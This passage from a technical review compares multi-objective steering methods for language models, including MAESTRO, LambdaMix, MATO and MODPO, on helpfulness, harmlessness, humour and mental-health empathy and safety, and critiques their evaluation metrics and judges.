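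Karouzos and Aletras' tests of LambdaMix, which mixes one adapter per objective, include a real case much like model X. On Qwen3.5-9B, their version of the PRISM method had a mean inner product of 0.836 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.910 for LambdaMix. PRISM's two scores each moved by less than 0.09 points over the sweep, and 12 of its 20 steps were reversals, while LambdaMix's scores moved by more than 1.9 points. By the formula above, steering accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.074 gap, and the rest comes from LambdaMix's higher scores overall.

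A wider span is not always better, because a model can widen its span by getting worse. In the same study, on Qwen3.6-27B, a routing method had an accuracy span of 0.767 on maths problems with formatting instructions, compared with 0.483 for LambdaMix. The extra range came from settings with lower accuracy, and the routing method had a lower hypervolume than LambdaMix.

Reversal counts are sensitive to noise because Karouzos and Aletras count any fall larger than a millionth. A model that ignores the weights but varies at random would show about 10 reversals in 20 steps. A model stuck at one score would show none, as happened with PRISM on one of the two rewriting scores. Readers therefore need to consider spans and reversals together.

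He et al. instead use Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the settings with the order of the results. It is 1 if the results put every pair of settings in the right order and −1 if they put every pair in the wrong order. They order the results by the angle of each result's two scores from a reference point, which measures the balance between the scores rather than their size. If a user raises the weight on safety and the safety and empathy scores go from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.3), the balance measured from (0, 0) shifts toward safety. The change therefore counts as correct even though the model has become less safe.

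Their conditioned model and their fixed-weight models both had a perfect tau of 1.00, while Rewarded Soups averaged 0.98 and Rewards-in-Context 0.85. The conditioned model's result is stronger evidence because it covered eleven settings, while the fixed-weight models covered only five. Five settings would fall into perfect order, in either direction, about 1.7% of the time by chance, compared with about 1 in 20 million for eleven.

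### MAESTRO against one model per setting

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO, which reads percentages from the prompt, with five other methods on LLaMA-2-7B. All methods used the same training data and adapter settings, and replies had at most 128 tokens. The table shows harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five runs, and the training time on one type of GPU.

| Method | GPU-hours | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Worst-served preference |
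|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven fixed-weight models | 101.94 | not given | not given | not given |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.976 | 0.293 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 1.124 | 0.407 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.828 | 0.024 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.766 | 0.315 |
| MAESTRO | **8.95** | **10.59** | **1.320** | **0.760** |

MAESTRO's lead was larger on humour and helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 8.87 against 6.98 for the next best. Its high score for the worst-served preference is partly by design, because it is trained more on weights with a low weighted sum.

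The methods' results were much closer on summaries. MAESTRO and Bone Soups had hypervolumes of 1.478 and 1.470, a difference well within the variation between runs, and both Panacea and Bone Soups had a higher mean inner product than MAESTRO. Summary quality and faithfulness barely conflict, so better steering could improve the results only a little.

The most important comparison is with fixed-weight models, but its results are given only as plotted fronts, without published numbers. In those plots, MAESTRO matches or beats the eleven models on the chat tasks. It is unclear how large any lead is, or whether it exceeds the variation between runs.

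The compute comparison is more reliable. Each fixed-weight model took about 9.3 GPU-hours, and MAESTRO covered every setting in roughly the same number of GPU-hours as one of them. This would save a developer about 91% of the compute if they needed eleven weight vectors, but almost nothing if they needed only one.

MAESTRO also benefits from its prompt, which describes each objective in terms that suit the scorers. Its description of humour begins "keep it brief and casual", and the humour classifier favours brief, casual replies. The fixed-weight and merged models don't take their weights from a prompt and appear to have been trained without these descriptions. Lee and colleagues found that removing the descriptions reduced performance most on humour and helpfulness. The wording may therefore explain part of MAESTRO's lead, separately from how it chooses its training weights.

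### LambdaMix against specialists and routing

Karouzos and Aletras used newer models and a wider range of competing methods. They trained two sets of five fixed-weight specialists, one set with GRPO and the other with GDPO. Within each set, the specialists were trained with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the weight on the first objective. They also adapted HoE (hierarchical mixture of experts), which trains two specialists, merges them into a third, and trains a router to combine them according to the weights. They tested every method on the same 1,354 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness.

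At equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 5.586 on helpfulness and 8.487 on harmlessness. The GDPO specialist trained for equal weights scored 5.040 and 7.747, and it came from the stronger of the two sets of specialists. The table gives hypervolumes for all four models, using the better set for each.

| Model | Before training | Five specialists | HoE | Prompt-conditioned model | LambdaMix |
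|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6204 | 0.7560 | 0.7580 | 0.7466 | **0.7913** |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.6850 | 0.7409 | 0.7602 | 0.7760 | **0.8735** |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.6972 | 0.7518 | 0.7657 | 0.7962 | **0.8547** |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3669 | 0.4712 | **0.7844** | 0.4402 | 0.7625 |

HoE won on Olmo 3 7B, and again on the same model on maths with formatting instructions, by 0.5581 to 0.5291. Olmo started from much lower scores than the Qwen models, so training had more room to change it. HoE's helpfulness score spanned 6.1 points on Olmo but only 0.8 on Qwen3.5-9B. Even plain adapter merging steered Olmo with no reversals, compared with 8 in 20 on Qwen3-4B. Routing and merging both depend on specialists that differ from one another, and the Qwen specialists may have been too similar.

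HoE also needs more training than LambdaMix. It used 96,000 sampled replies over three stages, while LambdaMix used 32,000. Merging two specialists took 64,000, and a set of five took 160,000. These counts don't account for differences in running time. The tables don't report variation between training runs, so small gaps such as the one on Olmo could be noise.

### Why fixed-weight models lose at their own weights

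LambdaMix beat a fixed-weight model by about 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness at the weights that model was trained for, where it should be hard to beat. The prompt-conditioned model also beat the fixed-weight model at equal weights, scoring 5.380 on helpfulness and 8.164 on harmlessness, even though it barely responded to its weights.

One variant in Karouzos and Aletras' ablation helps explain this. It fixed both the adapter mixture and the reward weights, so it was effectively a fixed-weight model with two adapters instead of one. Its hypervolume was 0.8203, against 0.7409 for the five GDPO specialists together. About 60% of LambdaMix's lead over those specialists therefore appeared without training on different weights. The second adapter, or the adapters' starting values, may help the model learn more from 500 updates.

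He and colleagues found similar leads for their conditioned model, MOC. For humour and helpfulness, its hypervolume was 14.18, compared with 6.77 for fixed-weight models. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it was 10.22, compared with 9.05. MOC had eleven settings and the fixed-weight models had five, which favours MOC, but six extra points are unlikely to explain why its humour and helpfulness score was twice as high.

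These results suggest that the fixed-weight models weren't close to the best that training could achieve. A conditioned model can beat a fixed-weight model trained for the same number of updates, but that doesn't show whether it would beat one that the developer tuned separately or trained for longer. The comparison with that stronger fixed-weight model matters more for a company choosing one default.

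### Why prompts worked in one test and hardly at all in the other

MAESTRO puts the weights in the prompt and had the best Pareto fronts in most of its own tests. In LambdaMix's tests on Qwen3.5-9B, however, a prompt-conditioned model's helpfulness score changed by only 0.300 over the whole weight sweep, compared with 1.931 for LambdaMix. MAESTRO and that prompt-conditioned model differed in several ways.

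| Feature | MAESTRO | Prompt-conditioned model in LambdaMix's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Percentages in plain English, at the start | Decimals beside labels such as "pku_helpfulness", at the end |
| Description of the objectives | Yes | No |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 8 |
| Training passes over each batch | 4 | 1 |
| Main model | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |

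The missing descriptions probably hurt, because it's hard to tell from a label such as "pku_helpfulness" what the scorer rewards. But MAESTRO also lacked descriptions and still covered much of its front, so they can't be the whole explanation. The training settings look more important. MAESTRO's learning rate was ten times as high and it used each batch four times, so it had much more opportunity to learn what the percentages mean.

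The size of the main model may matter too. The prompt-conditioned model's harmlessness score spanned 1.205 on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 1.684 for LambdaMix, but only 0.379 on Qwen3.5-9B. Its helpfulness score varied little on both.

LambdaMix has an advantage when training is short. Changing the user-set weights changes the model's parameters directly, so the model doesn't first have to learn to read an instruction. But neither study tested the other's method, and each team chose the settings for the rival methods it ran. A fair comparison would use the same model, scorers and learning rate for both methods, along with MAESTRO's full prompt. Until someone runs it, LambdaMix's tests show that one prompt recipe steers weakly, but not that prompts in general are a poor way to supply weights.

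### MATO: smooth steering against higher scores

Luo and colleagues compared methods that require training with methods that don't, using Qwen3-8B. They shifted weight between helpfulness and humour in steps of 20% and scored the replies with two reward models. The methods that require training were fixed-weight models, Rewards-in-Context and multi-objective decoding. The others were a prompt that lists each objective with its weight, a decoding method called OPAD that strengthens the prompt's effect, and their own method, MATO, which adjusts the frozen model's token probabilities.

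The trained methods steered smoothly, with settings spread evenly along their fronts, but scored lower overall than prompting and OPAD. Those two had badly spread settings, so changing the weights often had little useful effect. MATO scored high, and its settings were better spread than those of the other untrained methods. These results, like MAESTRO's fixed-weight comparison, come from plotted fronts rather than a table.

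Oddly, the trained methods scored lower even though they trained on the same reward models that judged them. Luo and colleagues suggest this happened because the test data differed from the training data. Another possibility is that training on HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset with fairly short replies, made a newer model write worse.

Their sample replies also cast doubt on the smooth fronts. When asked for a story about nuclear physics at 70% humour, the fixed-weight model replies that it isn't an expert and starts repeating itself, Rewards-in-Context offers to talk about the Big Bang instead, and MATO generates a story about a scientist who tries to turn breakfast cereal into energy. The humour scorer is the same classifier that Lee and colleagues used, so a model can move steadily up its scale without becoming any funnier.

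Putting the preferences in the prompt achieves most of MATO's gain in general quality. In a separate test, each of 945 requests came with four equally weighted preferences, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5. Qwen3-8B averaged 3.66 without the preferences, 4.19 with them in the prompt, and 4.30 with MATO. With two preferences, prompting scored 4.31 and MATO scored 4.33. With ten, prompting scored 2.97 and MATO scored 3.15. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token with two preferences, compared with 0.06 for prompting, so prompting is the better choice when there are few objectives and exact weights don't matter.

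In this comparison, the fixed-weight models took 143.77 hours to train, the specialists behind multi-objective decoding took 131.43, and Rewards-in-Context took 3.4. Lee and colleagues found a much smaller reduction from Rewards-in-Context, at 20.12 GPU-hours against 101.94. The reduction evidently depends on how researchers set up the method, so a ratio from one paper is a poor guide to another developer's training time.

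### Scorers that played no part in training

A model can raise its score by learning a reward model's quirks. To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored every method's existing replies with a different harmlessness model and a different helpfulness model. The replies were the same, so any change in the ranking came from the scorers.

MAESTRO still had the best Pareto front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. On both datasets, the front for Rewards-in-Context was well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

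On HH-RLHF, every method did worse on both objectives at settings that favoured harmlessness, because all of them had learned to refuse innocent questions. BeaverTails is a cleaner test because refusing is often right there. The check covered only harmlessness and helpfulness, so it can't show whether MAESTRO would keep its large lead on humour with a better humour scorer.

A second reward model also can't fully replace human raters, since two models trained on similar human comparisons may make the same mistakes. He et al. acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than their reward models. In the ProSocialAlign study, human raters compared whole systems at one set of weights per prompt. Their ratings show which reply they preferred, but not whether a change in the weights was noticeable. A direct test would show people two replies from the same model at different weights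 and ask which one emphasizes empathy more.

### Prompted frontier models

The head-to-head tests used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Much stronger models might follow numerical weights without special training. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested this for emergency triage, where a model decides how urgently a patient needs care. The prompt gave a ratio for how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to raise a false alarm. The researchers then used the model's decisions on 1,248 case variants to work out the ratio it had applied.

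Decision theory gives a threshold to compare the model's decisions with. If missing an emergency is R times as bad as a false alarm, one should treat a case as an emergency whenever its probability of being one is above 1/(1 + R). The threshold is 50% when R is 1, about 9% when R is 10, and about 1% when R is 100. A model that follows the instruction should therefore treat many more cases as urgent as R rises.

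OpenAI's GPT models and DeepSeek's models followed the requested ratios closely over most of the range when they could reason before answering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction, but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 0.1 and 100. In steerability terms, they had few reversals and a narrow span. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* concludes that this kind of steering is useful, particularly with more capable models, but that developers can't assume it will work.

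Triage is an easier test of numerical steering than writing to someone who has lost their job, because a cost ratio implies a threshold that a capable model can calculate. No such formula determines how a reply with 30% empathy should differ from one with 40%, and a prompted model has no access to the reward scores that those weights multiply. Someone could still run the same kind of test by prompting a frontier model for replies at eleven weight vectors, scoring them, and reporting the spans and reversals. The results would be a useful baseline for MAESTRO, LambdaMix and MATO, because a developer has little reason to train a steerable model if a stronger one already follows the weights in its prompt.

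## A test of five training methods in mental-health support

A reply that comforts someone in distress can also be dangerous, so mental-health support is a hard test of whether training can balance empathy and safety. In February 2026, Beikzadeh and colleagues compared five training methods on these two objectives, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter model. They collected questions from mental-health forums on Reddit and used 2,379 for training and 600 for testing. The starting model wrote five replies to each training question.

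### Patients played by GPT-5

The researchers used 150 patient profiles, or personas, instead of having patients rank these replies. They built the personas from their survey of 335 people with recent mental-health disorders. Each persona gives a person's age, gender, ethnicity, diagnoses, views on AI and ratings of what matters in therapy. The researchers used 100 personas for training and 50 for testing.

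For each training question, OpenAI's GPT-5 played 50 of the personas in turn and ranked the five replies on each objective. Each ranking gave the replies 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10 points, from first to last. The replies with the highest and lowest totals became the preference pair for that objective.

Adding up the points across personas removes most of the personalization. Suppose 30 personas rank a gentle reply first and a direct one last, while the other 20 do the reverse. The gentle reply gets 100 points and the direct one gets −100. If the other three replies fall between them, the resulting pair is the same as if all 50 personas had agreed.

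The researchers then trained a reward model for each objective, using RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model. The reward models identified the preferred reply in 81% to 93% of held-out pairs. The task was fairly easy, because each pair contained the best and worst of five replies, and the labels came from one model whose settings made its answers as consistent as possible.

### Joint-Loss DPO

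Two of the five methods train only for empathy. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the replies ranked best for empathy, and empathy-only DPO trains on the empathy pairs. A third method trains one DPO model for empathy and another for safety, then merges their parameters. The fourth, MODPO, uses the empathy pairs as the anchor and computes the margin with the safety reward model.

The fifth, Joint-Loss DPO, is the researchers' own. It needs no reward model, only a preference pair for each objective on the same question. Let g_k be the log-ratio gap between the replies ranked best and worst on objective k. The loss is

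$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{joint}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_k w_k\,g_k\Big)\Big]$$

Unlike loss weighting, Joint-Loss DPO adds the gaps before computing the loss, so progress on one objective can offset a failure on another. Suppose the weights are equal, β is 0.1, the empathy gap is 60 and the safety gap is −20, which means the policy has moved toward the less safe reply. The weighted total is 0.1 × (30 − 10) = 2, which is fairly good, so the loss pushes only weakly for improvement. Loss weighting would push about seven times as hard to correct the safety gap.

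The method also handles direct conflicts poorly. If the most empathetic reply is also the least safe, and the safest is the least empathetic, the two gaps are equal and opposite. At equal weights they cancel, and the model learns nothing from that question. With 60% of the weight on empathy, the loss pushes the model toward the empathetic reply without limit, however unsafe it is. MODPO's target instead depends on how much less safe that reply is.

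### Results for empathy and safety

GPT-5 played the 50 test personas and compared replies from two models at a time. Half the personas saw the replies in one order and half in the other, and the majority decided each question. The comparison also included the untrained Mistral model and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each win rate in the table is a model's average against its six opponents, and the last column averages the two win rates.

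| Method | Empathy | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy-only DPO | **93.6%** | 47.8% | **70.7%** |
| MODPO | 77.6% | 62.6% | 70.1% |
| Joint-Loss DPO | 70.8% | **62.7%** | 66.8% |
| Merged DPO models | 52.5% | 58.4% | 55.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.9% | 44.8% | 32.9% |

MODPO did better than merging and supervised fine-tuning on both objectives. It matched Joint-Loss DPO on safety and clearly beat it on empathy. The merged model's results are consistent with the weaknesses of parameter averaging found elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning may have taught the starting model little, because that model had written the replies it was trained to imitate.

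Beikzadeh and colleagues conclude that MODPO achieves the best balance, but this depends on how much weight safety gets. At the equal weights used to train MODPO, the empathy-only model has a slightly higher average win rate. MODPO has the higher average only when safety gets more than about 52% of the weight. Win rates are not rewards, so this doesn't mean that MODPO failed at its training objective. Many people would give safety more than half the weight in this setting, and for them MODPO is the better model.

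The win rates are also relative, so a safety win rate of 47.8% doesn't measure what share of replies were safe. Across all seven models, the average win rate can't exceed 50%, so the untrained Mistral model and GPT-4o must have averaged 37% or less on safety. At least one of them therefore did worse than the empathy-only model. The table shows that empathy-only training scored lower on safety than MODPO, but not that it made Mistral less safe than it was before.

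The researchers trained a safety-only model for the merge but left it out of the results, so it is unclear how much safety MODPO lost in exchange for its empathy.

They also trained MODPO at only one setting, with a weight of 0.5 on each objective. The results therefore don't show whether changing the weights steers the model, such as whether training with 80% of the weight on safety would produce a safer one.

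### Six objectives

The researchers next trained MODPO on all five qualities from the survey plus safety. For comparison, they trained another MODPO model on safety and four general principles of good conversation, the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of quantity, quality, relation and manner. A third version left out active listening, which overlapped heavily with the other qualities.

The six-objective model won 74.1% of its comparisons on overall preference. It beat the untrained model on 99.3% of questions and the Grice version on 65.5%. These figures imply that it beat the version without active listening on about 57.5%, so the sixth objective added relatively little. The 74.1% is a win rate against three other models, and most of the model's lead comes from beating the untrained one, so it doesn't measure how many replies a patient would find good enough. Beikzadeh and colleagues nonetheless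 interpret it as meaning that about a quarter of the model's replies fall short of what patients want.

Training made the six-objective model far more appealing but not measurably safer. GPT-5 judged it safer than the untrained model on about 54% of questions, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is disappointing for a method meant to protect safety while improving everything else.

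### What the clinicians agreed on

Six licensed clinicians then compared the six-objective model with the untrained one on 100 of the test questions. They didn't know which model had written which reply, and they could declare a tie. They preferred the trained model on all seven criteria, including safety. For empathy, they preferred it on 85% of questions.

However, the clinicians agreed on individual questions only slightly more often than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.184 on safety and 0.048 on overall preference. A low kappa can partly reflect lopsided votes. If every clinician picked the trained model 70% of the time, the untrained one 15% and a tie 15%, any two would agree on 53.5% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.048 would mean they actually agreed on about 56%. The clinicians could therefore generally prefer the trained model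 and still disagree about which questions were the exceptions.

The study also compared GPT-5's judgments with the clinicians'. Excluding ties, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' majority on overall preference 70.3% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with the majority of their colleagues 65.5% of the time. This is weak evidence for using GPT-5 as a judge, because GPT-5 picked the trained model on almost all of the 100 questions, and a judge that always picked the trained model without reading the replies would have scored about the same. The 70.3% figure also implies that the clinicians' majority favoured the trained model on only about 70% of the untied questions, far below the 99.3% that GPT-5 gave it across the full test set.

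The ranking of the five training methods comes entirely from GPT-5's evaluations. The clinicians never compared MODPO with Joint-Loss DPO, merging or empathy-only DPO, and the crowdworkers compared the six-objective model with the Grice version and with the untrained model.

### Why experts disagree

Experts often disagree when they judge such replies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model-written replies on eight factors after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Reliability, the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more on suicide and self-harm than on most other topics.

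Interviews suggested that much of the disagreement was principled. One psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and rated replies generously if they avoided it. Another put empathy and practical next steps first, because someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and not seek help again. In effect, the two psychiatrists gave safety and empathy different weights. Jafari and colleagues warn that averaging such ratings can produce a standard that none of the experts holds, and they recommend training methods that preserve the disagreement.

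More specific questions seem to help. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested VERA-MH, a structured rubric for rating how chatbots handle suicide risk. Agreement among clinicians was 0.77, and adding GPT-4o as another rater gave 0.76. *VERA-MH* (2026) credits narrower questions and their fixed order. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used seven specific criteria for replies to people with psychosis, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Three models agreed with the human consensus at kappas from 0.56 to 0.75.

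Scoring replies with these rubrics leaves less room for personal priorities than asking which of two replies is safer. A developer could use one of the rubrics to train a more reliable safety scorer.

### One model as patient, labeller and judge

GPT-5 both labelled the training pairs and judged the finished models. The test personas and questions were new, but any consistent mistake GPT-5 makes about safety would have affected both the training and the scores.

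Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much judges favour models trained with their help. They trained two copies of a model, each with help from a different judge, and had both judges compare the copies. They then calculated how far the win rate each judge gave its own trainee exceeded the average of the win rates both judges gave that trainee. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as judges and Mistral-7B as the trainee, the excess averaged 23.6% when the trainee learned to imitate text written by the judge, and 5.2% when it was trained with DPO on pairs the judge had labelled.

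The therapy study is closer to the second case, because Mistral wrote the replies and GPT-5 only ranked them. This kind of favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain most of a 99.3% win rate. It could matter more for small differences between methods, especially since Li and colleagues found more bias on subjective questions.

The 50 personas may also be much less varied than 50 real people. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients' questionnaire answers with those of real people who had the same total score. Unlike the real answers, the simulated ones cluster around the severity that the prompt implies, a difference that doesn't show up in the totals. Ranking replies is a different task, but GPT-5 might likewise play a typical moderately depressed patient each time. A patient's viewpoint also isn't ideal for judging safety, since someone in crisis may miss a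 risk that a clinician would notice.

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, March 2026), from a different group than the one that proposed SPA, used more independent judges. It used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in ten-turn conversations with simulated patients. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored nine skills of cognitive behavioural therapy and flagged four kinds of safety failure, such as not responding to a crisis.

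After training, the average skill score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.19 to 0.59 when Claude, the judge used in training, scored a set of test conversations. It also rose when two models that had no part in training scored the same conversations, from 0.44 to 0.76 with OpenAI's o3-mini and from 0.31 to 0.79 with DeepSeek-R1. In a separate blinded test, the scores given by two trained therapists rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the average rate of safety failures they found fell from 0.38 to 0.20. Claude's scoring gave a final rate of 0.13, so it somewhat underestimated safety failures.

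Huang and colleagues also compared training methods on skill, again with Claude as the judge. Supervised fine-tuning on real therapists' words scored 0.15, below the untrained model's 0.23. DPO scored 0.34, an automatically improved prompt 0.49 and GRPO 0.59. DPO and GRPO used the same reward and nearly the same number of scored conversations, but only GRPO kept learning from new conversations as the model changed. All five methods in the therapy study learned from a fixed set of replies, so online training may be able to produce a much better model than the study's best.

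### Safety as a weight, a penalty or a gate

Beikzadeh and colleagues call safety non-negotiable, but MODPO only gives it a weight, so a large enough gain in empathy can still outweigh a loss of safety.

TherapyGym also lets other qualities pay for safety failures, but it tests what happens without a safety term. Its reward adds the nine skill scores and subtracts 0.1 for each kind of safety failure. A one-point gain on a single skill, out of six, adds 0.167, which is more than enough to offset ignoring a crisis. Even this small penalty had a large effect:

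| Model | Average skill | Average failure rate | Failure to address a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Trained with the penalty | **0.59** | **0.13** | **0.10** |

Without the penalty, the model became much more skilled but slightly less safe, so improving its therapy skills did not also improve its safety. However, these scores come from the training judge, and the therapists found crisis failures in 20% of conversations with the penalized model, twice Claude's rate.

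Huang and colleagues also tried penalties of 0.2 and 1.0, but these often made training unstable. A developer therefore can't assume that a higher safety weight will always produce a safer model, because the method might stop working at that setting. A user moving a slider couldn't anticipate this.

*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) explains why even a large penalty doesn't guarantee safe responses. Its emotional-support model receives a penalty for choosing an unsafe strategy when the user is at high risk. In theory, the chance of an unsafe choice falls to zero as the penalty grows without limit. Real penalties are finite, and training includes some random exploration, so a few high-risk users may still get an unsafe response.

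A gate removes the trade-off from the reward. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MOCC-R1*, trained a counselling model with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{safety}}\sum_k \lambda_k r_k$$

where r_safety is 1 if a reply passes every safety check and 0 if it fails any. The weights λ_k are 70% for similarity to a real counsellor's reply, 15% for matching the counsellor's empathy, 10% for varied wording and 5% for format. (The full method also lowers the reward if the reply doesn't follow the model's stated plan.) An unsafe reply earns nothing, however empathetic it is. The developer could let users change the weights inside the sum without giving them any way to trade safety for warmth.

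The gate still depends on the judge that runs the checks, and it affects training but doesn't block unsafe replies afterwards. Every failing reply earns zero, so if a whole group fails, GRPO can't learn which reply was least harmful.

Zheng and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-5.5, for the final evaluation. Their model passed GPT-5.5's safety checks 99.76% of the time, but every model they tested, including those trained without the gate, passed at least 99.2% of the time. The test was too easy to show whether the gate helps. A better test would use prompts that ordinary models often fail, and would compare the gate with a weighted safety reward at different weights on empathy.
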